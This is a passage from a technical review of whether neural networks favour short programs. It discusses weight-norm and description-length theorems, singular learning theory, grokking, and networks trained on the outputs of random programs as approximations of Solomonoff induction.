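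Four bits is a small advantage, because a clearly visible collision can make the correct rule thousands of times as likely as its rival. A Bayesian predictor would soon abandon the common rule, so a model that still follows it is giving the demonstration too little weight. RIFT's average position error was 0.090 metres in two dimensions, about half of MaNGO's 0.177. Frequency may not explain the whole gap, because RIFT also represents motion and infers rules differently. But Xiao and colleagues report that RIFT became less sensitive to τ when given the full demonstration, as expected if the evidence outweighed the prior.

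### Extreme shocks in simulated economies

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) tested extrapolation with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which economists use to simulate how households, firms and policy respond to shocks. Xu trained predictors to estimate an economy's variables one quarter ahead from their current values and the next shocks. The training shocks were of ordinary size, and the test shocks were five times as large. Xu scaled the errors by each variable's usual spread.

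In the simplest economy, with 11 variables, errors on familiar paths ranged from about 0.004 to 0.08. Under the extreme shocks they were much larger, especially for the three sequence models (an LSTM, a transformer, and NextLat, a transformer that also learns to predict its next internal state):

| Predictor | Error under extreme shocks | After training on a wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.254 | 0.407 |
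| MLP | 0.379 | 0.393 |
| LSTM | 3.436 | 1.404 |
| Transformer | 3.824 | 1.498 |
| NextLat | 3.312 | 2.002 |

The last column shows results from training sets of the same size that included rare shocks and different government policies. Training on this wider range more than halved the LSTM's and transformer's errors. However, the range included the kinds of conditions used in the test, so the improvement shows the value of covering those conditions in training rather than better extrapolation.

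The linear model's advantage was smaller in other economies. In one with monetary policy, its error was 1.966, compared with 3.6 to 4.3 for the sequence models. Xu cautions that all the predictors were only modestly tuned, so the results show how standard methods perform on a common budget, not the limits of these architectures. Adding noise to the inputs or penalising large weights might reduce the failures.

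The most relevant case for simplicity bias is the European Central Bank's 230-variable model of the euro area and the United States. Xu used a linear version, so the same linear law generated both the familiar and the extreme data. Under extreme shocks, the sequence models still had errors of about 3.4 to 3.5, compared with 0.331 for the linear model. Xu describes the linear model's result as essentially exact, which seems generous.

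In a linear economy, shocks five times as large move the variables about five times as far, so always predicting the average would give an error of roughly 5. Errors near 3.5 suggest that the sequence models captured the direction of many changes but badly underestimated their size, possibly because LSTMs and transformers limit the size of their internal values, so their outputs stop growing in proportion to their inputs. This inductive bias of the architecture would prevent the models from extending even a simple linear law.

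### Separating simple rules from frequent ones

A bias toward simple laws and a bias toward frequent data often lead to the same prediction, and none of these experiments was designed to separate them. TailWorld varies how often a rule appears, but different values of bounciness take about the same number of bits to state. In the linear economy, a simple law applies to every training example, but the training data doesn't include the extreme states. The sequence models' failure to extrapolate to those states shows that their bias toward linear laws was too weak, but doesn't show what they would do if a complex law were more common than a simple one.

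A modified TailWorld could test that. Suppose a ball bounces around a room with eight coloured walls. Under the simple rule, it keeps its speed at every bounce. Under the complex rule, each wall multiplies the ball's speed by its own fixed factor, and the red wall's factor is 1. If each of the other seven factors takes 4 bits to state, the complex rule needs about 28 extra bits. Both rules appear in training, but the complex one is 16 times as common.

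The demonstration then shows a single bounce off the red wall, which fits both rules equally well. When the ball in the new scene hits the blue wall, a model biased toward frequent data will predict that its speed changes by blue's factor, while a model biased toward simple rules will predict that its speed stays the same, provided the bias is strong enough to overcome the 16-to-1 odds.

A Bayesian predictor that had learned the training mixture would follow the complex rule. As with the fixed Markov chains, the 28 extra bits no longer matter once it has learned both rules.

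Varying the training frequencies would measure any simplicity bias that remains. A predictor guided only by frequency should switch rules when the two are equally common. A predictor with a 3-bit simplicity bias would switch to the complex rule only when that rule was eight times as common as the simple one. Repeating the experiment with more walls, which make the complex rule longer, would show whether the required ratio rises with the rule's length. If the ratio doubled for every extra bit, the bias would grow with rule length at the same rate as in the universal prior.

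## Mathematical results linking network weights to program length

Under the universal prior, each extra bit of program length halves a rule's prior probability. A theorem could establish how closely networks follow that rate for all programs, while an experiment can estimate it for one network on one family of rules. Researchers have looked for such a theorem using three properties of a network: the total size of its weights, the number of bits needed to describe them, and the volume of weight settings that give nearly the same loss.

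### The smallest weights that can run a program

Weight decay, the training penalty on large weights, usually improves performance on new data. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proposes an explanation. In a certain kind of network, the minimum size of the weights needed to compute a function is closely tied to the length of the shortest program that computes it.

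The network is a looped transformer. It applies one block of attention and fully connected layers to its own output again and again, and its context grows by one position after each pass, so it never runs out of time or memory. Every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ and no larger than a fixed maximum. Let $\|\theta\|_p^p$ be the sum of the absolute weights, each raised to the power p. For ordinary weight decay p is 2, which gives the sum of squares. The theorem says that

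$$\min_{\theta\ \text{computes}\ f} \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where the ratio of the two sides approaches one as K(f) grows.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Each non-zero weight adds at least δᵖ to the norm, so a network with norm Nδᵖ has at most N non-zero weights. Neurons that receive only zero weights do nothing, and deleting them leaves at most about N neurons. A program can then list the remaining weights, using about log₂ N bits for each weight's position and a few more for its value, or about N log₂ N bits in total. Since no program for f is shorter than K(f), N must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

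The other half turns a program into a network. It stores the program's bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries of a large matrix. A non-zero weight can be in many places, so its position alone carries many bits. A small circuit reads the matrix cell by cell and copies the program into the context, and a fixed set of weights simulates a universal machine that runs it. In the limit, a program of n bits needs about n/log₂ n non-zero weights, all of size δ.

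The ratio approaches one very slowly. For a program of a million bits, the limiting formula gives about 50,000 weights, but the matrix in the proof would have about 375,000. At a trillion bits, the proof's matrix still has about twice as many weights as the formula gives. A better choice of matrix size would narrow the gap, but the theorem still can't be used to rank rules only tens or hundreds of bits long.

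The fixed step δ matters because the lowest-norm networks in the proof use only the smallest allowed weights, so their norm is in effect a count of non-zero weights. Practitioners usually train with floating-point numbers, whose spacing shrinks near zero. If four neurons carry the same signal, four weights of ¼ can replace a single weight of 1, and the sum of squares falls from 1 to ¼ although the number of weights rises. In ordinary training, a network can therefore have a small norm without having few non-zero weights.

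### From the smallest norm to a prior

Training with weight decay minimises the loss plus a coefficient times the norm of the weights. Musat proves that, for increasingly complex tasks, the global minimum compresses the data almost as well as the best hypothesis under a prior of 2^(−K(f)). The result requires the coefficient to grow with the logarithm of the best total description length, because with a constant coefficient the penalty would grow more slowly than program length. Each non-zero weight of size δ should add about 10 bits to the penalty when that length is 1,000 bits, and about 20 bits when it is a million.

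The norm can't simply replace K in the prior. If each function had prior weight β^(−N), where N is its smallest norm, the weights would sum to infinity for any fixed β. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, but the weight of each would fall only as fast as β^(−K/log₂ K), so the number of functions would grow faster than their weights shrink.

A small minimum norm also doesn't imply that random weights often produce the function. Musat considers looped networks that grow without limit and have independent random weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. Whether the first kind of network might favour short programs in some other way remains open. Musat's result is compatible with the bias that Mingard and colleagues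 measured, because they studied finite networks without loops.

The equivalence concerns the best network of any size that computes f on every possible input. Gradient descent may never find that network. However, a companion result applies to any looped network of this kind that fits n training examples perfectly and always halts. With high probability, its error rate on new examples is below roughly

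$$\frac{N\log_2 N + CN}{n},$$

where N is again the norm in units of δᵖ and C is a constant that the proof doesn't specify. For N = 10,000 and a million examples, the first term is 13%, however many weights the network has in total. This is closer to an explanation of why weight decay helps, although it still depends on the fixed step.

### Description lengths that favour short programs

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a new training objective instead of analysing weight decay. They start from a two-part code. For a prior α over weight settings h, inputs X and labels Y, the total description length is

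$$-\log_2 \alpha(h) \;-\; \log_2 p(Y \mid X; h).$$

Ordinary training minimises only the second term, and the first depends entirely on the choice of α.

Shaw and colleagues call a code universal if, for every dataset, its shortest total length exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant. A code achieves this if its networks can compute every computable function and its prior gives each function f at least one description of about K(f) bits. No single transformer can compute every computable function, because it has a fixed number of layers and a limited context. The theorem therefore concerns a family of growing transformers. For this family, there are priors that keep the shortest total length within a constant of the best that any program could achieve under matching limits on time and memory. As those limits increase, the guarantee approaches that of a universal code.

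The proof compiles a universal machine into a transformer. The number of layers determines how many steps the machine can run, and learned tokens placed before the input store its program z. The prior assigns this setting of the weights a probability of 2^(−|z|) and assigns zero to every setting the compiler doesn't produce. This prior satisfies the theorem, but it would be useless for training because it excludes nearly all networks.

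A second theorem covers a more practical prior, in which groups of weights share Gaussian mixtures. Gradient descent can, at least in principle, minimise the resulting description length. Describing a compiled program z again takes |z| bits plus a constant. A longer computation doesn't need a longer description, because the layers share their weights. Unused positions on the program tape add no bits, because the code leaves their values random.

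Shaw and colleagues tested this objective on parity, which has a very short program but is hard for transformers to learn. They compared networks that started from random weights with one that started from a hand-built solution. All of them fitted the training data perfectly, and the researchers then tested them on longer strings.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
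|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Description length | 870 | 100% |

The objective favoured the hand-built solution by about 2.8 million bits, but training from random weights did not get close to it. In a simpler experiment with a two-layer network, the learned prior had collapsed into a single broad peak. The hand-built solution used several narrow peaks, which make the weights much shorter to describe. The failure on parity therefore seems to come from the search, not the objective. The failure also means that a strong explicit preference for short descriptions isn't enough to make a network find a short program.

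Shaw and colleagues' bound grows with the square of the program's length if the network stores the program in its fully connected layers instead of the tokens. Musat's sparse matrices avoid this quadratic growth in looped networks because a list of their non-zero weights is only about as long as the program.

### The local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures a trained network's complexity using the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient.

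For example, if a network has a single weight w and its excess loss is w², then w can lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½. If the excess loss is w⁴, the minimum is flatter and λ is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights, λ is d/2. Neural networks have many redundant weights, so their λ can be far smaller than d/2.

A Bayesian learner favours a region of weight space for fitting the data and for being large. After n examples, it can't reliably detect loss differences much smaller than 1/n, so the relevant volume is about n^(−λ). If L is the average loss per example in natural-log units, the data have a probability of about e^(−nL) in that region. Multiplying the two and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy,

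$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n.$$

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior weight.

Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50, but the first solution's loss is 0.01 higher. After 10,000 examples, the higher loss adds 100 to the first solution's free energy, while the larger λ adds 368 to the second's, so the learner prefers the first. The two free energies are equal when 0.01n = 40 ln n, at about 42,600 examples. After 100,000 examples, the higher loss adds 1,000 and the larger λ adds 461, so the learner prefers the second. The Bayesian penalty on free parameters has the same form, with half the number of parameters in place of λ.

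Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to minimum description length by proving that there is a two-part code whose length for n examples exceeds the ideal by λ ln n, plus smaller terms. The code divides the distributions that the network can represent into cells and gives shorter codewords to cells that fill more of weight space. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, neither of which is realistic for a language model trained on text.

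The theorem also concerns length in a code built from the architecture, which differs from program length. If random weights often compute a function, that function has a short program given the architecture, because a program can list the functions in order of probability and specify a position near the top. The reverse doesn't always hold. For example, parity has a short program, but random weights rarely compute it.

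### Compressing language models

To test the link between λ and compression, Urdshals and colleagues used language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. They repeated this at many points during training and compared the results with estimates of λ made by sampling weights near the trained ones.

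Models with a larger estimated λ generally needed more values. The relation was nearly linear over much of training, with an R² of 0.98 for the models in the main comparison, although the fits exclude some checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues treat this partly as a check on their estimates, since nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer and the estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings.

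This supports a connection, but it is a weak test of the formula behind it. A less formal argument in the paper gives the number of bits per weight as about

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Since λ is at most d/2, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight when ε is 0.5, but even the coarsest grid in the experiment takes about two. Constants that the formula omits must therefore account for most of the precision. The formula also predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of values, whereas the reported line is for the number itself. Both λ and the required precision rose during training, and any other quantity that grows steadily during training might correlate with the required precision almost as well. A comparison between models at the same loss would therefore be more convincing.

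### Grokking on modular addition

Modular addition gives the clearest example of weight decay favoring one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon fitted all of the roughly 3,800 training pairs but learned to add the others only much later, with no new data, a pattern known as grokking.

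Once a network has memorised the training pairs, its loss is close to zero and the gradient from it is very small. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so the network drifts towards solutions that fit the same data with a smaller norm. Memorising the labels takes about 26,000 bits, and each new training pair adds more. Nanda and colleagues found that the network eventually represented numbers as rotations and added them by combining angles. This method uses the same weights for every pair, so its norm doesn't have to grow with the data.

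In this task, the solution with the smaller norm also has the shorter program. It would also have the lower free energy, provided that its λ is smaller, since both solutions fit the training data. But none of the theorems is needed to explain the result, and Musat's doesn't apply to an ordinary transformer without loops. Weight decay is also only part of the explanation. Teney and colleagues almost eliminated the delay on a similar task by changing the activation function, which suggests that the architecture can make the general solution easy to find without a long period of shrinking weights.

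### Bayesian learning as bounded Solomonoff induction

Suppose a Bayesian learner averages over every setting of a network's weights, and the settings that compute a predictor f have total prior probability P(f). Because the learner is a mixture, its total log-loss on any data exceeds that of f by at most log₂(1/P(f)) bits. If the network can run every program within certain limits on time and memory, and P(f) falls no faster than exponentially with program length, then the learner's excess loss over each of those programs is at most a constant plus a multiple of the program's length. In this sense, Bayesian learning on a transformer or a recurrent network would be a bounded form of Solomonoff induction.

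Suppose, for example, that 10,000 weights act as an interpreter and each must be correct to 5 bits, that each bit of the program requires 2 bits of precision in some other weight, and that no other weights matter. A 1,000-bit program then has a prior probability of at least 2^(−52,000). An excess loss of up to 52,000 bits is negligible over a billion tokens, but the bound is too loose to be useful for a thousand-token prompt.

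The main unproved step is that no other weight matters. If each of a billion spare weights had to stay within half of its range to avoid disturbing the interpreter, the bound would grow by a billion bits. Shaw and colleagues avoid this problem by designing a prior under which spare weights add nothing to the bound. Musat's results on independent random weights suggest that an ordinary random prior may not avoid it in very large looped networks. Even if it did, practitioners train one network by gradient descent rather than averaging over all of them. The bound would also leave open whether short programs get the most probability, since dominance doesn't require a preference for simplicity.

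Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, hypothesize that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction more closely than other predictors do, both when they respond to a prompt and when gradient descent trains them. Their first piece of evidence is that neural networks can emulate any Turing machine. A recurrent network can emulate a universal Turing machine with as few as 1,058 neurons. However, many such constructions need unlimited precision because they store the machine's memory in the digits of a neuron's value. A 16-bit value could hold at most 16 bits of that memory.

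Young and Witbrock also suggest that one network could represent a mixture of machines by averaging the weights of networks that emulate each one. This fails in general. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if the weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Averaging those weights gives (0, 0), and the network then always returns zero. They acknowledge a related difficulty, that the averaged network would have to track the states of many machines in the same neurons, and leave the question for future work.

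Their other main evidence is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a random network contains smaller networks that can reach similar accuracy when trained alone. They infer that random networks contain something close to every program. But a subnetwork that trains well on a task must still be trained before it is a program for that task, and finding such subnetworks for many tasks doesn't show that one exists for every program.

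Young and Witbrock cite contrary evidence from tests by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, which they read as showing that transformers generalise well on tasks that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, but do worse on tasks that need more powerful machines. They therefore also offer weaker hypotheses, such as that transformers resemble a mixture over finite-memory machines. But the transformers in those tests also did poorly on most of the finite-memory tasks, including parity, so the tests support this hypothesis less than Young and Witbrock suggest. The hypothesis also gives up the universality that distinguishes Solomonoff's prior.

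### A lower bound on the universal prior

Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that training a language model approximates the universal prior M, and that the model's next-token predictions approximate those of Solomonoff induction.

Their proof wraps the language model in a program. For any text x, the model's predictions can drive a compressor, which encodes x in about as many bits as the model's total log-loss on it. The program consists of this compressed text, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed for generating a continuation. The model's weights become part of the universal machine, so their length doesn't count. Adding up 2 to the power of minus the program's length over all seeds gives a quantity $\overline{M}(x)$. These are only some of the programs that produce x, so

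$$\overline{M}(x) \le M(x).$$

As the model's loss on $x$ falls, the compressed text becomes shorter and $\overline{M}(x)$ rises. Wan and Mei conclude that training brings $\overline{M}(x)$ closer to $M(x)$.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reply that a lower bound can rise without converging to M(x). For example, a program of perhaps 50 bits can print a string of a million zeros. A model that treats every symbol as a fair coin flip encodes this string in a million bits, so $\overline{M}(x)$ is around 2^(−1,000,000). If the model learns to give zero a probability of 0.9, the encoding shrinks to about 152,000 bits. The lower bound has risen by a factor of about 2^848,000, but it is still negligible beside M(x), which is at least 2^(−50). Proving convergence would require showing that all the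 programs outside the construction contribute little to M(x), which a lower loss doesn't show.

The result on predictions has a similar gap. Wan and Mei derive that $\overline{M}$'s probability for the next token is about one quarter of the language model's, and the factor disappears after rescaling. The same would be true of the coin-flip model, so the result shows only that the construction returns the predictions it was given. Zenil and colleagues report that a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes that $\overline{M}$ is already close to M on the text so far. That assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

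Leaving out the length of the weights also means that each trained model defines a different universal machine, and so a different M. A network that had memorised its training text could encode that text in almost no bits and would count as an excellent approximation on it. The invariance theorem doesn't solve this problem, because the constant it allows could be as large as the network.

Wan and Mei also used their theory to choose examples for prompts. On text classification tasks, such as spam detection, they found that examples helped more when the model had low confidence in the right answer. The finding is useful, but it isn't much evidence for the theory, because almost any account of learning predicts that a model gains more from examples it doesn't already handle well.

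Zenil and colleagues also argue that minimising next-token loss makes a model match the distribution of its training data, and that the loss includes no list of programs and no weighting by length. This is correct, but the architecture, the optimiser or the choice of data could still give a trained network a preference for short programs. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn a bounded version of Solomonoff induction.

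### Whether generalisation requires a universal prior

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that any adequate account of generalisation needs a universal prior. Their claim relies on the no-free-lunch argument, their version of M, and the premise that networks have something like a bias towards short programs.

The theorems support parts of that premise. Musat shows that transformers can represent any computable function if their resources can grow, and that minimising the weight norm can favour short programs in the limit. Shaw and colleagues prove the same representation result and show that a suitable objective can also favour short programs in the limit. Urdshals and colleagues show that volume in weight space acts as a description length, but only in a code that the architecture defines. None of these results proves that gradient descent on an ordinary network favours short programs in general,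 and in the parity experiment it clearly missed one. Ebtekar and colleagues themselves describe the evidence about networks as preliminary.

The claim that generalisation requires a universal prior also goes further than their theorem about how well their version of M predicts. Suppose a network's total log-loss on some data is 10,000 bits, and its code and weights contain 500 bits of information about the data that the observer lacked. The theorem implies that their version of M would then have a log-loss of at most about 10,500 bits. Random numbers in the network's code don't loosen this bound, however many there are, because they carry no information about the data.

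Wherever a network predicts well, the ideal predictor also predicts well, apart from any advantage the network gets from information it already contained. This doesn't imply the converse, that a network predicts well wherever the ideal predictor does, so it doesn't show that a successful network must resemble the ideal predictor. A network with a much narrower bias, such as towards low-sensitivity functions, could generalise well on all the tasks people give it and still fail on most short programs.

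## Networks trained on the output of random programs

No theorem yet shows that ordinary training biases a network toward short programs. A more direct approach is to build that bias into the training data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of randomly sampled programs. They drew each instruction at random, so a program's probability fell exponentially with its length, as it does under the universal prior.

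The network then has to predict the output of unknown programs by in-context learning. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, because the model is trained on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones.

### What a network should learn from samples

Suppose a toy machine reads coin flips as its program and has only four programs:

| Program | Prior weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
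| 0 | 1/2 | 000000… |
| 10 | 1/4 | 010101… |
| 110 | 1/8 | 001001… |
| 111 | 1/8 | 011011… |

After the output 00, only programs 0 and 110 remain possible. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so the Bayesian mixture predicts 0 next with probability (1/2)/(5/8), or 0.8. After 01, programs 10 and 111 remain, and the probability that 0 comes next is 2/3.

Now suppose a network trains on 8,000 outputs from this machine, with no information about the programs. On average, 5,000 outputs begin with 00, of which 4,000 continue with 0 and 1,000 with 1. The network has to make the same prediction for all 5,000, because their first two bits are identical. If it gives 0 a probability of q, its total log-loss on the third bit is

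$$-4000\log_2 q - 1000\log_2(1-q).$$

This comes to 5,000 bits at q = 0.5, about 6,700 at q = 0.99, and a minimum of about 3,610 at q = 0.8. The network should therefore learn to output 0.8, the mixture's own prediction, without calculating any program's length.

The same argument works for any mixture μ and any network π. The network's expected log-loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[-\log_2 \pi(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[-\log_2 \mu(x)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

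The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, and the KL divergence is zero only when the network's predictions equal the mixture's.

Sampling from the universal prior is much easier than computing it, but some programs run forever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limit the programs' length, running time and output. The resulting mixture is computable and approaches the universal prior as the limits rise. With any fixed limits, however, it leaves out every output that takes too long to compute, even if the program that produces it is short.

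The training set must also be large enough for the frequencies of outputs to match their prior weights. The network needs enough capacity to represent the mixture. Unless it finds shortcuts, this could mean running many programs in parallel, with about one layer for each step of computation. The optimiser must also find the right network parameters, and the failure on parity in Shaw and colleagues' experiment shows that this is not guaranteed. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions about capacity and optimisation unrealistic, and acknowledge that convergence follows from them tautologically.

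The network is not told which machine or instruction frequencies were used, so it also has to learn the prior from the samples. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* describes an ideal learner for this problem. The learner has a prior over universal priors and, like Solomonoff's, is uncomputable.

### Sampling the programs

The reference machine runs BrainPhoque, a variant of a minimal programming language from 1993 called Brainf\*ck. A program works on a tape of 200 cells, each holding a number from 0 to 16. It has seven instructions:

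- `<` and `>` move to a neighbouring cell.
- `+` and `-` raise or lower the number in the current cell by one, wrapping round between 16 and 0.
- `.` prints the number in the current cell.
- `[` and `]` enclose a loop that repeats until the current cell is 0.

For example, `+[.]` prints 1 forever. The program `+[.++]` prints the odd numbers from 1 to 15 and then leaves the loop, because adding 2 to 15 wraps round to 0. If each instruction has probability 1/7, the shorter program has a prior weight of 7⁻⁴ and the longer one 7⁻⁶, so the prior odds favor the shorter program by 49 to 1.

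The machine draws a new instruction only when it reaches the end of the program so far, which avoids generating code that never runs. It ignores unmatched closing brackets, so every program is valid. Each program runs for up to 1,000 steps and prints up to 256 symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues disabled an instruction for reading random bits, so the programs were deterministic.

Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences. A particular string of ten instructions has a probability of about one in 280 million, so most programs of that length probably never appeared in training. To approximate the mixture on unseen programs, a network has to generalise from the ones it trained on, and its inductive bias affects how it does so.

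Most of the outputs were also monotonous. Grau-Moya and colleagues classed a sequence as boring if it was shorter than 256 symbols, if its program was still longer than 100 instructions after they removed redundant code, or if more than 70% of it repeated at some fixed interval. Only about 0.02% of uniformly sampled programs passed this filter. They then fitted a simple model of which instructions tend to follow which in the programs that passed. Sampling from this model raised the pass rate to 2.5%, but the main results come from networks trained on uniform samples.

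Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the mixture remains universal when programs are sampled unevenly, provided three conditions hold: the new distribution is computable, every finite program has nonzero probability, and the probability of a program prefix approaches zero as the prefix gets longer. Sterkenburg had proved a similar result in 2017. The proof uses a code that converts fair coin flips into instructions with the desired frequencies. Attaching this converter to the original machine gives another universal machine, and feeding that machine fair coin flips produces the new distribution. Choosing how to sample programs is therefore equivalent to choosing a reference machine.

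### Results on three kinds of data

The researchers compared transformers, LSTMs, plain recurrent networks, and recurrent networks with a stack or tape for memory, each in three sizes. The largest transformer, tiny by the standards of language models, had six layers and represented each symbol with 256 numbers. The main measure was regret, the total extra log-loss compared with a predictor that knows the true source.

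The first kind of data came from variable-order Markov sources, in which the number of past bits that affect the next one varies. For example, the next bit might depend only on the last bit if that was 0, but on the last two if it was 1. Such a source corresponds to a binary tree with a probability at each leaf. Context tree weighting (CTW), an algorithm from 1995, computes the exact Bayesian mixture over all such trees up to a chosen depth, which was 24 here. Its prior is a limited analogue of the universal prior. It favors smaller trees, because every decision to split a branch or end it halves the tree's weight. A tree with one leaf has a prior weight of 1/2, and a tree with two leaves has 1/8.

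Average regret ranged from about 8 to 18 bits per 256-bit sequence and fell as the networks grew. The largest transformer matched CTW, and the largest LSTM came close. On one example sequence, the transformer's predictions were nearly identical to CTW's at every step. These results are good evidence that a network can learn a Bayesian mixture from samples, at least over sources as simple as these.

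The match did not extend to longer sequences. On 1,024-bit test sequences, the transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after position 256, and their regret was often ten times that of the other designs. LSTMs did best. Any dominance the transformers had over these sources therefore ended at the training length. Grau-Moya and colleagues attribute the deterioration mainly to the signals that tell a transformer each symbol's position. Young and Witbrock agree, noting that the network had never received the signals for positions beyond 256, and suggest that encoding relative positions might help.

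The second kind of data combined 15 formal-language tasks, including parity, string reversal and binary addition, from earlier tests by Delétang and colleagues. Each sequence contained several examples of one task, and the networks trained on all 15 tasks together. The largest transformer had the lowest regret and the highest accuracy by a clear margin, but transformers again failed on longer sequences.

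The third kind of data was program output. Average regret stayed below about 70 bits per sequence, whereas guessing uniformly among 17 symbols would give a loss of 1,046 bits over 256 symbols. Larger networks generally did better, and most networks predicted more than 90% of the symbols correctly. However, a predictor that only detected and copied a repeating pattern would also do well on most of these outputs.

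Regret rose with the length of the underlying program. A predictor with a universal prior would show this trend, but so would almost any other, because longer programs tend to print less regular sequences. A better test would compare regret on sequences that look equally irregular but have shortest programs of different lengths.

### A bound in place of the true mixture

For the Markov sources, CTW gave the exact predictions that the networks should approach. The true mixture for program output was unknown, because computing it would have required finding every program that could print each sequence. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used an upper bound on the mixture's log-loss.

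They shortened the program that had produced the sequence by removing pairs of instructions that cancel out, such as `+-`, unnecessary brackets, and any instruction that first ran after the last symbol was printed. This often cut a program's length by a third. Each remaining instruction adds log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits to the bound, so if the shortened program has 20 instructions, the mixture's log-loss on the sequence is at most about 56 bits. The true loss could be much lower, because the bound counts only one of the programs that print the sequence, and a shorter one may exist.

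All the networks had a lower average loss than the bound. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider this non-trivial because the bound uses the program that generated each sequence, which the networks couldn't access. But the result doesn't show how close the networks came to the mixture. If the bound is 56 bits and a network's loss is 30 bits, the mixture's loss could be 29 bits or 5.

The bound from shortened programs adds very little once a network's loss falls below it. By the KL argument above, no predictor can have a lower expected loss than the mixture on sequences sampled from that mixture. Each network's average loss is therefore also an upper bound on the mixture's loss, apart from sampling error, and a tighter one. Later work removed the need for a bound by enumerating a limited set of programs exactly.

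The researchers also tested whether networks trained only on program output could handle the other two kinds of data. Transformers did best on the formal-language tasks, but their accuracy stayed below about 60%, and Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the improvement as small. On the Markov sources, LSTMs transferred best. (For this test, the researchers retrained the networks on programs that print only two symbols.)

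These comparisons used uniform guessing as the baseline. A network that had learned only to count frequencies and copy recent patterns would probably also beat that baseline on both kinds of data. Training another network on simple repeating sequences would have shown how much of the transfer depended on the programs.

### From random computation to natural data

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) used random neural networks in place of a programming language and tested transfer to real data. He passed strings of random characters through networks with random weights, sometimes through several in a row. This computation cannot add information to a string, but it can add structure by making some characters and patterns recur predictably.

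The distribution of the networks' weights is the prior, and the resulting mixture dominates every source in the class the networks define. Bloem argues that further passes extend this class. With suitable recurrent networks, the mixture approaches the universal distribution as the number of passes and the permitted string length grow.

Transformers trained on this data predicted six simple datasets better than chance without further training, and larger ones did better. On some datasets, they also beat a Markov model that counts which characters follow which within the same sequence. This is a more meaningful baseline than chance, which simple counting already beats on most data. However, the transformers did worse than the Markov model on some synthetic sources designed so that a better predictor than the Markov model exists. When Bloem fine-tuned the pretrained models on real data, they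 learned faster and generalised better than models without this pretraining.

Both of these methods sample from a fixed distribution. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead change the distribution during training. They start two transformers, a generator and a learner, from random weights. The generator writes programs in a language much like BrainPhoque, and the learner trains to predict the programs' outputs. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator for programs that suit the learner's current abilities.

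Each program's reward measures how closely the weight change that its output would cause lines up with the learner's recent weight changes. Output that the learner already predicts well causes almost no change, and random bytes cause changes in unrelated directions, so both should earn little reward. Rewarding programs for output that is hard to predict would not work, because inserting random bytes makes any output harder to predict without adding anything to learn.

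As a control, Cowsik and colleagues trained learners on programs from a fixed prior that favours short programs, much as Grau-Moya and colleagues did. As computing power increased, these learners' loss on natural data fell much more slowly than under self-play, and they showed little in-context learning. The researchers also searched 164 million programs from the fixed prior for recognisable mathematical sequences. They found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. During self-play, the generator had written programs for all of these by round 512.

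This shows how much the coverage condition matters in practice. The exact mixture contains a short program for the Fibonacci sequence and would soon predict the sequence correctly, but a network has little chance of learning it from samples in which it never occurs. If one ignores the limit on program length, the theorem about uneven sampling implies that the fixed prior and any single version of the generator are both universal and differ only in their reference machine. Yet the generator's programs were far more useful for training, so universality alone is a poor guide to which programs a network should train on.

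Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on strings from random grammars. These learners did better than the self-play learners on text and code, but much worse on images, music, audio and speech. The self-play learners were the only ones to improve on all six in-context tasks. They reached almost 100% accuracy at reversing strings, following stack operations and recalling paired items. When adding two numbers, they got the four lowest bits right after about four examples and the four highest after about eight.

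Under self-play, loss on natural data followed a power law in the amount of computation C:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

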